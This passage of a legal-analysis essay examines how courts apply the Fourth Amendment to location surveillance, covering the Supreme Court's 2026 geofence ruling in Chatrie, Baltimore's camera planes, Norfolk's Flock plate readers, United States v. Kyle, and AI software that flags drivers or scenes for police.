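The first step alone produced 209 location points, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025). One of the three names was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed for a residential area right after it. In his dissent, Justice Alito listed the evidence that may have followed from this lead, including a gun matching the robber's, a confession, and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the teller. Chatrie pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal over the location data, and the judge sentenced him to 141 months.

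Eighteen of the nineteen accounts belonged to people who had merely been near a credit union on a Monday afternoon, unless some of them were accomplices. Police tracked the locations of eight of those people beyond the circle and learned the names of two. Such requests were not unusual. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

### Why two hours of data is a search

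A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia, ruled in 2024 that police had not searched Chatrie, because he had voluntarily exposed only two hours of his movements to Google. The full court reheard the case, split seven to seven on that question, and upheld the conviction in a one-sentence ruling. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held, six to three, that obtaining his location data was a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of the six.

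Kagan relied mainly on *Carpenter* and argued that Location History is more intrusive than the cell-site data in that case. Cell-site data had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History records a phone's location about 720 times a day and can estimate which floor of a building it is on. Roberts had written in *Carpenter* that police could reconstruct the past of anyone who became a suspect. Kagan extended the point to places, arguing that people who visited any place that later interests the police, such as a crime scene, a protest march or a house, have in effect been watched all along. She also treated Location History as more personal than a phone company's records, because few people know that cell-site logs exist, while Google's users look up their Location History to find a restaurant they liked or see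 how far they walked.

The government mainly argued that two hours of location data reveal too little. It cited *Knotts*, the 1983 beeper case, and said that one stop at a doctor's office does not disclose the reason for the visit. Kagan replied that a single trip to an abortion clinic or a criminal defense lawyer can be as private as any routine, and that a geofence lets police choose such a place and find out who went there. More broadly, she replied that the Fourth Amendment has never applied only after an intrusion "goes too far". Agents need a warrant to bug a phone call however short it is, and in *Katz* they recorded just eighteen minutes. She thought this was even more true when officials can choose, with hindsight, which two hours to search in a database that holds everything.

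The government also conceded at argument that following someone into a private home for two hours would "probably" be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan thought the government had thereby conceded the case. She reasoned that an officer cannot know in advance where the data will lead, so whether he is conducting a search cannot depend on what he finds.

On the third-party doctrine, the government argued that *Carpenter* was different because people can do without Location History, as about two-thirds of Google's account holders did. Kagan doubted the figure, which seemed to include people in countries where the service is illegal. She also noted that Google prompted users repeatedly and warned owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not mention how often Google would record users' locations. Her main objection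 was that nearly everything on a smartphone, including email and photographs, requires a similar opt-in. If each opt-in ended the user's constitutional protection, she reasoned, *Carpenter* would protect only people who carry a phone and never use it.

### Gorsuch's property argument, and the dissent

Justice Gorsuch agreed that police had searched Chatrie, but he would have decided the case on property grounds. The Fourth Amendment protects "effects", which at the founding meant most kinds of personal property. Google's terms called the data "your" information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete it. Virginia's computer crime law also classes computer data as property. In Gorsuch's view, Chatrie did not give up the records by letting Google store them, just as a driver does not give up a car by handing the keys to a valet. Gorsuch read "search" in its old dictionary sense of looking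 through something to find something. He therefore thought the government's search began when it made Google go through the data at the first step, before any officer had seen a result.

Alito answered that even if the files were Chatrie's property, the police never received them. Google had used the files to make a spreadsheet of where certain phones had been, and in Alito's view nobody owns the historical facts of his own movements. If Chatrie had written a private memoir of the robbery, Alito argued, he could not object to police asking the proofreader whether Chatrie had been at the credit union.

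Gorsuch's approach strongly protects a diary-like record that the user controls, but it would do little to protect the home-care worker whose car the plate readers logged, because she cannot edit or delete those readings and they belong to whoever runs the cameras.

In dissent, Alito first argued that the Court should not have taken the case. Police had relied on a magistrate's warrant, so Chatrie was nearly certain to lose under the good-faith exception. Google had also moved Location History onto users' devices in July 2025 and could no longer answer such warrants. On the merits, he thought *Carpenter* favored the government, because police had obtained two hours of data, centered on a public place, from a service that people could decline. Justice Barrett agreed with him on that point and said she had no quarrel with *Carpenter*. Justice Thomas joined only the part of the dissent about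 whether to decide the case.

His complaint about obsolescence is weaker than it looks. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although Google was the only company known to comply. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) cites Starbucks as a company whose app collects precise locations, with no stated limit on how long it keeps them. Police would now normally need a warrant to obtain those records.

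### What remains of the mosaic theory

The mosaic theory depends on how much data police accumulate. If two hours of phone location data is enough for a search, the amount no longer matters for that kind of data. The Fourth Circuit panel had kept the amount as the test. In *Geofence Warrant Decision Exposes Hole in Fourth Amendment Law*, Kerr told Bloomberg Government that the panel had distinguished "a little bit of surveillance" from a lot. The Supreme Court has now refused to draw that line.

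In a footnote, Kagan raised much the same puzzles that Kerr had raised against the mosaic theory in 2012. She asked whether police who could take six hours of data freely could take six in the morning and six more after lunch, and whether a parallel federal investigation would double the allowance. Kerr had offered such questions as reasons for treating a technique as always a search or never one. Kagan treated obtaining phone locations as always a search. Kerr's *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* (2026) supported the government, but he too had argued that the short duration should not decide the question.

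Aggregation still matters in Kagan's opinion when a court decides whether a search occurred. Phone location data is special because the government can draw on a record of all of a person's movements, in public and in private, which Kagan called "a virtual panopticon". A court therefore asks whether the database as a whole is that revealing. If it is, taking any part of it is a search. The amount taken matters only to the warrant, which must limit the search.

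Police therefore need a warrant for the driver's phone location data, even for one Thursday morning. It is less clear whether they need one for her plate records. Kagan limited *Knotts* to "rudimentary" technology, and a camera network that keeps searchable records for months is not rudimentary. But she also distinguished *Knotts* because the beeper surveillance there covered only public roads, while a phone goes with its owner into houses and doctors' offices. Plate readers also cover only roads, and they miss most of each trip because they record the car at only eleven points.

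Under an all-or-nothing rule, if a plate database is protected, then looking up a single reading of a stolen car would be a search. Judges who dislike that result could decide that no use of plate data is a search, even over many months. The older approach in the *Jones* concurrences, which allows short tracking but not long tracking, would avoid both results. Kagan did not overrule it for cars on public roads, and the driver may do better relying on it than on *Chatrie*.

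Alito asked whether police now also need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments, and doubted that the majority's limitation to location data would last. Bank records can show which church a person gives to and whether she has seen a psychiatrist, yet *Miller* leaves them unprotected. Kagan did not explain why, except to repeat *Carpenter*'s contrast between phone locations and the "limited" information in *Miller* and *Smith*. Software that analyzes payments could therefore reveal much the same information without being covered by the ruling.

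### Probable cause without a suspect

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to determine, for each of the three steps, whether police had probable cause and whether the warrant was specific enough.

The dispute over probable cause is about what place the police were searching. The government treats Google's records as the place and says police had good reason to think the records would help solve the robbery. Older law gives this view some support, because a warrant has never required a suspect, only a likely location for the evidence. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), which Kagan cited, the Supreme Court allowed police to search a student newspaper's office for photographs of people who had attacked officers, although the police suspected nobody at the paper.

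Judge M. Hannah Lauck, who ruled on Chatrie's motion to suppress the data, looked at the users instead. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, she held that the warrant lacked "particularized probable cause". According to ZwillGen's *Federal Geofence Search Warrant Decision Emphasizes Need for Particularity* (2022), she found none that covered all nineteen people, and most geofence warrants have the same defect. The arithmetic supports her if each account counts as a separate place. Even if the robber's phone was certainly among the nineteen, the chance that any given account was his was one in nineteen, or about 5 percent, rising to one in three by the third step. The police had also said they were looking for witnesses, which raises the chance that a given account held evidence if a witness's account counts as evidence.

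Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have ruled at once that the second and third steps were unlawful. The warrant said only that officers would "attempt to narrow down" the list and gave no criteria for choosing whom to follow. Officers first asked for additional data and identities for all nineteen users, and cut the list only because Google insisted. Three of the nine people they then followed had traveled to or from private homes, a school and a hospital. Jackson was concerned that no magistrate had assessed the reasons for picking those nine. Officers could probably address this by returning to the magistrate before each step, though this would cause some delay.

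Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former magistrate judge and a group of law professors have asked the Fourth Circuit to hold the warrant too broad. Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* reported on October 20, 2026 that the court had scheduled argument. Chatrie himself will probably gain nothing because of the good-faith exception. NC Criminal Law expects that it will "almost certainly" apply, and most of the Fourth Circuit's judges had already voted to apply it before the Supreme Court took the case.

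### The Fifth Circuit's ban

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has gone much further. *United States v. Smith* (2024), unrelated to the 1979 phone-number case, arose from the armed robbery of a mail driver in Mississippi. The court held that a geofence warrant is always a general warrant, and so invalid however carefully it is drafted. To find the phones inside the boundary, Google had to search all 592 million accounts with Location History, and the police could name a place and a time but no person. The court still allowed the evidence because the officers had acted in good faith with little law to guide them.

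McKool Smith, a law firm, suggested in 2024 that the law might settle between the two appeals courts' positions, with judges assessing geofence warrants case by case. Kerr argued similarly in his brief that such warrants are not inherently general. The Supreme Court has since rejected the Fourth Circuit panel's view that there was no search, but has not decided whether the Fifth Circuit was right to ban these warrants.

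The ban depends on the view that checking an account by computer counts as searching it, even if nobody learns anything from it. On that view, all 592 million users were searched, and no magistrate could find probable cause for that. The problem is that any database query checks entries it does not return, even a query for one named suspect. If a search happens only when a person sees a result, police searched nineteen accounts, and a warrant might cover them. Gorsuch's opinion leans toward the Fifth Circuit's view, since he thought the search began when Google rummaged through the accounts. Judge Berner of the Fourth Circuit took nearly the opposite position. Venable's *Fourth Circuit Dodges Constitutionality of Geofence Warrants* (2025) reports that Berner would have found no search at the first step and required a warrant for the other two. Kagan wrote that the search occurred when police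 acquired Chatrie's data, and she did not discuss the accounts that Google had checked but not returned.

The same disagreement will matter for software that flags people. A system might screen a million drivers and show an officer ten of them. If the automated screening counts as a search, the police have searched a million people without suspicion. If it doesn't, at most those ten have a search to challenge.

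### Towers, search terms and prompts

A tower dump is a list of the phones at one cell tower, and it works like a geofence with a less precise boundary. Roberts reserved judgment on tower dumps in *Carpenter*. They are probably searches now, because Kagan wrote that police conduct a search whenever they access a phone's historical location information, and she expressly included cell-site data. It is less clear whether a warrant can authorize one. In February 2025, Andrew Harris, a federal magistrate judge in Mississippi, applied the Fifth Circuit's ban and refused four FBI applications for tower data. The government sought review, and tower dumps were again before a court in Mississippi in August 2026.

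Police can also search by what people type. In the arson investigation that led to *People v. Seymour* (2023), police asked Google who had looked up the victims' address. The Colorado Supreme Court found that police had interfered with the defendant's property interest in his search history by copying it, and Gorsuch cited the case for that finding. The Colorado court still admitted the evidence because police had acted in good faith. After *Chatrie*, the government can still argue that a search term is information given to a company, as in *Smith v. Maryland*. But Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things on a phone, and according to NC Criminal Law, this casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital records generally.

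Investigators can also search what people type to chatbots. In October 2025 Forbes reported a federal warrant that required OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. Homeland Security agents were pursuing the administrator of child abuse sites on the dark web. He had told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT and had shared some of his prompts, including a question about Sherlock Holmes meeting a character from *Star Trek*. This request was narrower than a geofence warrant, because the agents already knew that their suspect had typed those words, and few other people could have. A request for everyone who had asked a chatbot about a particular poison would be much broader, and would include people with innocent reasons for asking, such as novelists and worried parents.

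In each of these cases police were investigating a known crime, so a magistrate could compare what they asked for with what had happened. Police took the circle and the hour from the robbery, the address from the arson, and the prompts from the undercover conversation. A magistrate could not make that comparison for a request to see whose travel looks odd, so after *Chatrie* police could not ordinarily get a phone company's or an app's location records for that purpose. The driver's alert came from roadside cameras whose records police could already consult. *Chatrie* does not settle whether they need any reason to look at those records, a question raised in *United States v. Kyle* (2026), where officers searched plate records without investigating a known crime.

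## Recording a whole city: Baltimore's planes and Norfolk's plate cameras

Jones, Carpenter and Chatrie were criminal defendants who wanted to keep location evidence out of their cases. Residents of Baltimore and of Norfolk, Virginia, who had not been accused of a crime, sued because their police departments were recording everybody. Both groups relied on the same Supreme Court precedents in the same federal circuit. The Baltimore residents won in 2021, and the Norfolk residents lost in January 2026.

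### Baltimore's planes

In 2016 Baltimore's residents learned that police had been flying camera planes over them for months, and the city dropped the planes after an outcry. It brought them back openly in 2020 for a six-month trial funded by a private foundation. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), the planes photographed about 32 square miles every second and covered around 90 percent of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day, weather permitting. The contract allowed flights only in daylight and limited the resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, so each appeared as a dot, though the equipment could have exceeded both limits.

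Police could ask for an analysis only after a murder or attempted murder, a shooting with injury, an armed robbery or a carjacking. The contractor's analysts then used the recorded images to follow the dots to and from the scene, list where they had stopped, and track the people they had met. The contract also let analysts use street cameras, gunshot detectors and plate readers, which could help identify the person a dot represented.

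The contractor was supposed to keep images for only 45 days. Auditors from New York University's law school found that it had kept everything from the first three months indefinitely. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police asked about a crime the planes had captured that day, so it kept the images from most days.

The plaintiffs were community organizers. One of them, Erricka Bridgeford, went to the scenes of shootings as soon as she could, so she was more likely than most residents to be recorded near a crime scene. The trial judge, Richard Bennett, refused to stop the flights, and a panel of the Fourth Circuit agreed. The planes had stopped by the time the full court heard the case, but police still held 14.2 percent of the images, connected with about 200 investigations. By eight votes to seven, the court ruled that looking at the data was a search and that police had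 violated the Fourth Amendment by running the program without warrants.

Bennett had thought the planes could track people only briefly, because the dots were anonymous and tracking stopped at sunset. Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote for the majority that the data in *Jones* and *Carpenter* had gaps too. The GPS device in *Jones* tracked a Jeep rather than its driver, and the phone records in *Carpenter* sometimes placed Carpenter only within an area of four square miles. Most people move about by day and sleep at home, so an analyst could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house and resume tracking from there the next morning. Gregory mentioned, but did not rely on, the auditors' report that analysts had watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and had listed eleven stops that one vehicle made over three days.

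The city also argued that the planes were only one tool, since police needed other records and further investigation to identify the person behind each dot. Gregory replied that investigators in *Carpenter* had needed other information too, and that a search happens when police access the data that makes their deductions possible, even if they need other sources to complete them. He thought Baltimore's program was worse in one respect, because the government itself recorded everyone, whereas phone companies had collected the data in *Carpenter*.

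Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote the main dissent. He thought the case was moot and objected that the majority had overruled a trial judge on a record of fewer than a hundred pages. He pointed out that the Supreme Court had let police photograph a backyard from a thousand feet and had allowed aerial photographs of an industrial site that showed objects half an inch across. He also saw the program's lack of a target as a point in its favor. Analysts began with a crime and followed whoever had been there, much as officers stop every driver at the drunk-driving checkpoints that the Court upheld in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990). Baltimore had 335 murders in 2020, and Wilkinson predicted that cities denied one tool would choose something more intrusive, such as Chicago's network of at least 35,000 street cameras.

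His complaint about the thin record is fair, because the majority relied partly on common sense and a study of phone data for its view of what analysts could do from day to day. The checkpoint comparison is less convincing, because a driver at a checkpoint knows that police have stopped her and loses a few minutes, while a resident under the planes could not know whether an analyst had followed her home.

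### Norfolk's cameras

Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued over 176 cameras that Norfolk rents or buys from Flock Safety, a private company. Judge Mark Davis of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia described the system in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026). The cameras stand in 75 clusters, mostly at busy intersections, in commercial areas and near freeway ramps. AI software reads each plate, and the system also records the car's make, color and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers. An officer can search by plate, by description or by camera. The city keeps the records for 21 days, though files that officers download can last longer.

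Over four and a half months in 2025, the cameras photographed one plaintiff's car about 475 times and the other's about 325 times. Both cars were among the 5 percent that the system recorded most often. Even so, it fully matched each plate only two or three times a day on average. On days with more than one match, the readings were typically 45 to 50 minutes and a few miles apart.

Davis held that the plaintiffs could challenge the collection of their records but not searches of the database, because nobody had looked up their plates outside the lawsuit. The city then argued that photographs nobody looks at cannot reveal anyone's movements. Davis said the city would win on that view, but he also considered what the database could reveal if an officer did search it. If he had not, residents whom police had never looked up could hardly get a judge to examine the system. If software scored every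 plate in the database, those residents could then argue that police were searching their records along with everyone else's.

On the merits, Davis compared the view from Norfolk's cameras to Baltimore's aerial photographs, each covered by a black sheet of paper with 75 holes punched in it. Carpenter's phone had produced 30 to 50 times as many location points a day as the cameras did. Norfolk's system cannot track a car between camera clusters or follow the driver when she gets out, and it usually cannot show where a trip began or ended.

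Davis found support in rulings on pole cameras, which police mount on utility poles to watch one place. A federal judge in western Virginia had recently upheld the use of two cameras that recorded when and how often a man visited his girlfriend's business. Davis reasoned that a lawful camera outside a church could show who attends it, so a camera is not unconstitutional just because it reveals one private fact. Gregory had distinguished pole cameras from Baltimore's planes because the cameras stay in one place and generally capture single trips. Norfolk's system falls between the two, since each camera watches one spot but all of them feed one searchable database.

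Davis said the cameras could become too intrusive at some point, but "not today". In a footnote, he said the result might follow the concurrences in *Jones* if a city had a camera at every street corner. He declined to rule on systems that did not yet exist.

He also treated a Virginia law that took effect in July 2025 as some evidence of what privacy the public expects. As he summarized it, police may use plate records only to investigate a reasonably suspected crime, to find missing or endangered people, or to respond to an alert for a listed vehicle. The law would protect the home-care worker more than his reading of the Constitution does. If police must suspect a crime before they consult the records, they cannot use the records to look for people whose travel seems odd.

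### The appeal, and San Jose

Schmidt and Arrington appealed to the Fourth Circuit, the court that decided the Baltimore case. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer (2026), filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* on April 13, and several groups filed supporting briefs a week later. One of these groups, the Policing Project, argues in its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* that the technology's wide-ranging capabilities make the program a search. According to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, its own brief stresses that police use linked databases to pool the locations of people they don't suspect, and that these databases keep records for different lengths of time.

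The appeal is still pending, and the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* after these briefs were filed. The ruling helps the plaintiffs because it treats obtaining even two hours of location data as a search. But Justice Kagan reasoned that the phone database held a record of nearly all of a person's movements, and Davis found that Norfolk's cameras do not record that much.

In October 2026 a California trial court dismissed *SIREN v. San Jose*, a challenge to warrantless police searches of records from nearly 500 plate readers. The plaintiffs were SIREN, an immigrant-rights group, and CAIR California, a Muslim civil rights group. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represents both with the ACLU of Northern California. Nishar and Crocker (2026) say in EFF's *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling* that the judge ignored the importance of the Supreme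 Court's rulings on aggregated data, including *Chatrie*, and that they will appeal.

San Jose has nearly three times as many cameras as Norfolk but also nearly three times the area, so the two networks are about equally dense. The San Jose judge dismissed the case on a demurrer, a challenge to the complaint itself, before either side had to prove how much the cameras capture. Davis let the Norfolk case continue at the same stage, and later found no search only because of the evidence about gaps.

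### Gaps, identities and storage

The difference between Baltimore and Norfolk comes mostly from the gaps between Norfolk's cameras, which recorded only a few points on a journey. Baltimore's planes recorded entire outdoor journeys while they were flying.

Ease of identification cannot explain why the two cases came out differently, because it gave Norfolk's residents the stronger argument. A dot over Baltimore was anonymous until an analyst connected it to a house or a plate, while a Flock camera identifies the car at once. In his black-sheet comparison, Davis assumed that police already knew which vehicle they were looking at, and he still found no search.

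How long a city kept its data seems to have mattered less than the gaps in its coverage. Gregory stressed that Baltimore's images went back at least 45 days. But according to Davis, a Virginia appeals court found Norfolk's cameras less intrusive than Baltimore's planes even for the period when Norfolk kept plate records for 30 days.

A short storage period does, however, offer substantial protection against software that looks for patterns. The home-care worker drives north every fourteen days, so a 21-day archive never holds more than two of her trips, too few to establish a routine. A five-month archive would hold ten or eleven. Her protection depends on police deleting the software's results along with the records, since a score kept from each trip could preserve the pattern after the photographs are gone.

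### Can software fill the gaps?

The Norfolk plaintiffs' experts showed that plate readings can help reconstruct a route a driver might have taken on a given day. Davis thought a computer model that relies on regional traffic data was "starkly different" from a record of where someone went. A car that passes two cameras 45 minutes apart may have taken the usual road slowly, or its driver may have stopped at a clinic. The model would suggest the usual road, based more on how other drivers travel than on what this driver did.

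Davis also rejected what he called the plaintiffs' jigsaw theory, under which using a tool is a search if police can combine its data with other sources to work out someone's movements. He reasoned that the more police work it takes to fill the gaps, the less the tool itself has captured. He read the Baltimore ruling as consistent with this, because the planes had recorded the movements and police mainly needed to find out whose they were. That is a fair reading of Gregory's opinion, but its language on deduction is broad enough for the plaintiffs to argue the opposite on appeal.

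The argument about police work is weaker when software does the work. If officers have to tail a car, interview neighbors and collect doorbell footage, the time and effort limit how many people they can investigate this way. Justice Alito made the same point in *Jones*, writing that privacy used to depend on practical limits. A system that combines plate readings with other records in seconds removes much of that effort. EPIC (2026) argues in its brief that police can already infer people's identities and other information by combining plate data with other data.

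Parsi argues in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* that Davis underestimates how analytics turn scattered records into surveillance. Parsi would treat mass collection of location data as a seizure, even if no one analyzes it. That rule would protect every driver, but it goes well beyond *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court found a search when police obtained location data from a company.

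Software can therefore fill in only some of the movements the cameras miss. It can make good guesses about regular movements, such as a commute, but poor ones about an unusual detour, which may be the most private part of the day. Software that flags people, however, does not need the missing movements. The program that picked out the home-care worker compared eleven readings with ordinary traffic and did not need data on where she parked. Under Davis's test, a system conducts a search only if it captures all or nearly all of a person's movements, so a program that looks for one suspicious habit would not be conducting a search, however many drivers it examined.

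### Cameras that report unusual behavior

Several judges who upheld police cameras have warned that AI could change the outcome. The Congressional Research Service quotes an Ohio federal judge, who asked in *United States v. Sturdivant* (2025) whether linking plate images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, would change the result. The judge thought such surveillance could go too far at some point but did not know when. A federal appeals court that upheld the use of pole-camera footage expressed a similar reservation about facial recognition, automated tracking and AI, because police could use them to build a much fuller picture of someone's life.

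These remarks are not rulings, and they concern how much police might learn about one person. The Congressional Research Service names sustained tracking of a particular defendant and more comprehensive plate data as likely points of conflict. Neither matches a program that collects a little data on each of a million people and reports ten of them.

Such programs already work on video. *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* (Ferguson 2025) describes real-time crime centers, where officers watch feeds from many linked cameras, more than 32,000 in Chicago. The software breaks each frame into pixels, finds the edges of objects and matches them to patterns it has learned, often from labeled images, so it can pick out every car, person and bag. Officers use it to watch live feeds, search old footage for a red hat or a white van, and receive alerts.

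Some alerts flag something unusual for the scene, such as movement in an empty park at two in the morning, a person walking in through an exit, or a bag that seems out of place. Others flag behavior. Developers train the software on videos of fights or convenience store robberies, and it looks for similar movements. Ferguson considers behavior recognition more prone to error, because the difference between an assault and a bear hug depends on context.

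Ferguson argues that using this software across a city's cameras is a Fourth Amendment search. He stresses that the software actively searches, unlike an officer who watches a screen. It does search in the everyday sense, but comparing a shape with pictures of bicycles does not invade anyone's privacy. His argument from *Jones* and *Carpenter* is stronger. Once the software has labeled every person and vehicle, police can trace any of them back across cameras and days, which makes surveillance in a densely covered city more like Baltimore's planes than Norfolk's plate readers.

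An alert about the park, however, doesn't require tracking. It needs only one camera's view of one public place at one moment, which the pole-camera rulings suggest is not a search. The tracking cases therefore offer the least protection against the alerts in Ferguson's account that most resemble suspicion generation. Someone whom police approach because of such an alert would have to challenge the stop rather than the surveillance.

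### Reviewing a whole program

Gregory Brazeal (2020), in *Mass Seizure and Mass Search*, proposes rules to cover programs that intrude only slightly on each person. Police would need reasonable suspicion for less intrusive digital searches and a warrant for more intrusive ones. He models this rule on *Terry*, which he reads as the Supreme Court's response to the spread of stop-and-frisk. This rule alone would end any program that collects everyone's data, because police have no reason to suspect most people. So Brazeal would also let judges weigh a program as a whole, as the Court did in *Illinois v. Lidster* (2004) when it upheld a checkpoint where police briefly stopped drivers they did not suspect.

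Judges who weigh whole programs may allow a lot of surveillance, as Wilkinson's use of the drunk-driving checkpoints shows. But the checkpoint cases also set a limit that would help the home-care worker. In *Lidster*, police were looking for witnesses to a fatal hit-and-run, a crime they knew had happened. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down drug checkpoints because ordinary crime control could not justify stopping drivers without suspicion. If judges applied the same distinction to plate records, police could search them for cars that passed the scene of a murder, but not for drivers whose travel resembles a courier's.

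## Searching a plate database with no crime in view: United States v. Kyle (2026)

In May 2026 a plate reader on Deputy Sheriff Freddie Alaniz's patrol car in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, detected a car with California plates on the highway. Alaniz started following it. He had no report of a crime and knew nothing about the driver, Melisa Kyle, or her car, which was a rental according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026). He then went through the car's travel history to see whether it looked suspicious, as flagging software does for thousands of cars.

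He used two plate databases, including the national one run by Flock Safety, which also supplies Norfolk's cameras. *Reason* magazine reports that he typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reason for the Flock search. The databases returned more than 50 sightings from about a month. According to R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), the sightings let him trace the car from Missouri through Oklahoma toward the border of California and Arizona, and back. He pulled Kyle over for changing lanes without signaling, searched Flock again and questioned her about the places where cameras had seen her. Then he searched the car and found 91 pounds of methamphetamine.

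Accounts differ on whether the lane change came before Alaniz's first query. Smalley (2026), in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision*, puts the lane change first, which would have given Alaniz at least a traffic violation to look into. Reason puts the query first, which fits the finding of Judge Sara Hill, of the federal trial court in Tulsa, that Alaniz knew only that the car had a California plate when he ran the queries.

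On October 1, 2026, Hill suppressed the evidence on two separate grounds: the length of the stop and the query.

### How long the stop lasted

Police may stop a driver for a real traffic violation whatever their motive, so Kyle could not win by showing that Alaniz wanted an excuse to pull her over. But she could object under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) to how long he kept her there.

A Nebraska officer wrote a motorist, Dennys Rodriguez, a warning and then asked to walk a drug dog around his car. Rodriguez refused, so the officer made him wait for a colleague. The dog alerted seven or eight minutes after the warning, and the officers found methamphetamine. The federal appeals court thought the delay was too short to matter.

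The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that handling a traffic violation includes ordinary safety checks, such as looking at the driver's license and insurance and searching for outstanding warrants, but not looking for drugs. An officer may ask about other things meanwhile, but he needs reasonable suspicion if his questions lengthen the stop. This applies whether the extra time comes before or after he writes the ticket, because otherwise he could delay the ticket until the dog arrived.

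Hill separately found that Alaniz had unlawfully prolonged the stop. The plate records matter here too, because Alaniz used them to question Kyle. If he obtained them unlawfully, prosecutors could not cite them to justify keeping her. But an appeals court could uphold the suppression on the length of the stop alone, without deciding whether the query was a search.

*Rodriguez* would do little to protect the home-care worker whose fortnightly trips set off an alert. An officer who wrote her a quick warning and let her go would comply with *Rodriguez*, whatever he had learned about her from the software.

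### Why Hill treated the query as a search

The government relied on what the Supreme Court said in *Knotts*, the beeper case, about movements on public roads. *Oklahoma Federal Court Finds Warrantless ALPR Search Violated the Fourth Amendment* (MacLean and Zwillinger, 2026) describes how Hill distinguished that case. The officers in *Knotts* used a simple device to follow one particular car, whereas a plate database continuously records every passing car and lets an officer reconstruct a trip afterward. Hill thought plate searches were approaching the "dragnet-type" surveillance on which the Court in *Knotts* had reserved judgment.

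She drew the rest of her reasoning from *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*. She rejected the government's point about public roads because cell phones "also move in public places where people can see you", and the Supreme Court still protects their location records. She also used an everyday comparison, much like Judge Douglas Ginsburg's stranger in *Maynard*. A friend might mention having seen your car near a store last week, but nobody expects a stranger, least of all a police officer, to produce a 30-day log of where it had been, with photographs. Hill concluded that people reasonably expect to be free of "persistent, dragnet-style surveillance" even in public.

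Her main concern was that police can catalog everyone's whereabouts and then use the records "for any purpose whenever convenient". One example is from May 2025, when Texas authorities searched 83,000 cameras nationwide for a woman who they said had given herself an abortion, according to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026). The sheriff said her family feared she would bleed to death and his office wanted to get her to a hospital. *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) notes numerous reports of officers using plate readers to stalk women.

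Strictly speaking, though, an officer's reason for looking usually determines whether a search was lawful, not whether one occurred. If Alaniz searched Kyle by retrieving a month of her sightings, a homicide detective who retrieves a month of a murder suspect's sightings also conducts a search. The detective can ask a magistrate for a warrant based on the murder and his grounds for suspicion. Alaniz had only a California plate, which no magistrate could have found sufficient for probable cause.

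Kyle also got a better result than Carpenter did, and probably a better one than Chatrie will, because Alaniz had no statute or warrant he could have relied on in good faith.

### Fifty sightings in a month

Hill acknowledged that plate data is less precise and less comprehensive than phone data, and the difference here was large. Kyle's car was sighted fifty-odd times in a month, or fewer than two times a day, while Carpenter's phone produced about 101 location points a day. Kyle's record had even fewer sightings per day than the one that failed to persuade Judge Davis in Norfolk.

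Some differences favor Kyle. Her records spanned several states and a month, while Norfolk keeps its own for 21 days. A driver's route between cameras is also easier to infer on a long highway trip than in a city. A driver who passes one camera in Missouri and another in Oklahoma probably took the interstate, while a driver who passes two cameras a few miles apart in Norfolk could have gone almost anywhere in between. But Kyle's records still don't show what most people would want to keep private, such as whom she visited and where she slept.

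Hill seems to have cared more about the kind of system Alaniz used than about how much it showed him. She followed *Chatrie* here, but Justice Kagan's reasoning in that case also depended on a database that recorded nearly all of a person's movements. Hill had no such finding for plate readers, so her focus on the kind of system is the most vulnerable part of her ruling.

MacLean and Zwillinger, lawyers at ZwillGen, think a more limited plate search could come out differently, since Hill's case involved 30 days of history, more than 50 observations and cameras in several states. If so, judges will have to decide how many sightings, from how many states, are too many. Kerr warned about this kind of counting in 2012, and Kagan rejected it for phones. The alternative is the all-or-nothing rule, which has an awkward result for stolen cars.

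### The judges on the other side

Hill herself wrote that "nearly every court" to consider plate readers had ruled the other way. After a Virginia ruling in October 2025, the vendor Flock Safety counted two federal appeals courts, twenty federal trial courts and four state appellate courts on its side in *Flock applauds Virginia Court of Appeals ruling affirming constitutionality of LPR cameras*. Flock has an interest in the tally, but nobody seriously disputes that most courts have sided with it.

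That Virginia case, *Commonwealth v. Church*, is typical. Police investigating an attempted rape and abduction in Norfolk used three Flock images to show that Ronnie Church had driven a different route from the one he described. WAVY, a local television station, reports that when police confronted him, he said he "may have made a U-turn". A trial judge suppressed the evidence, but the Court of Appeals of Virginia (2025) reversed, reasoning as in *Knotts* that Church had exposed his movements to anyone who cared to look.

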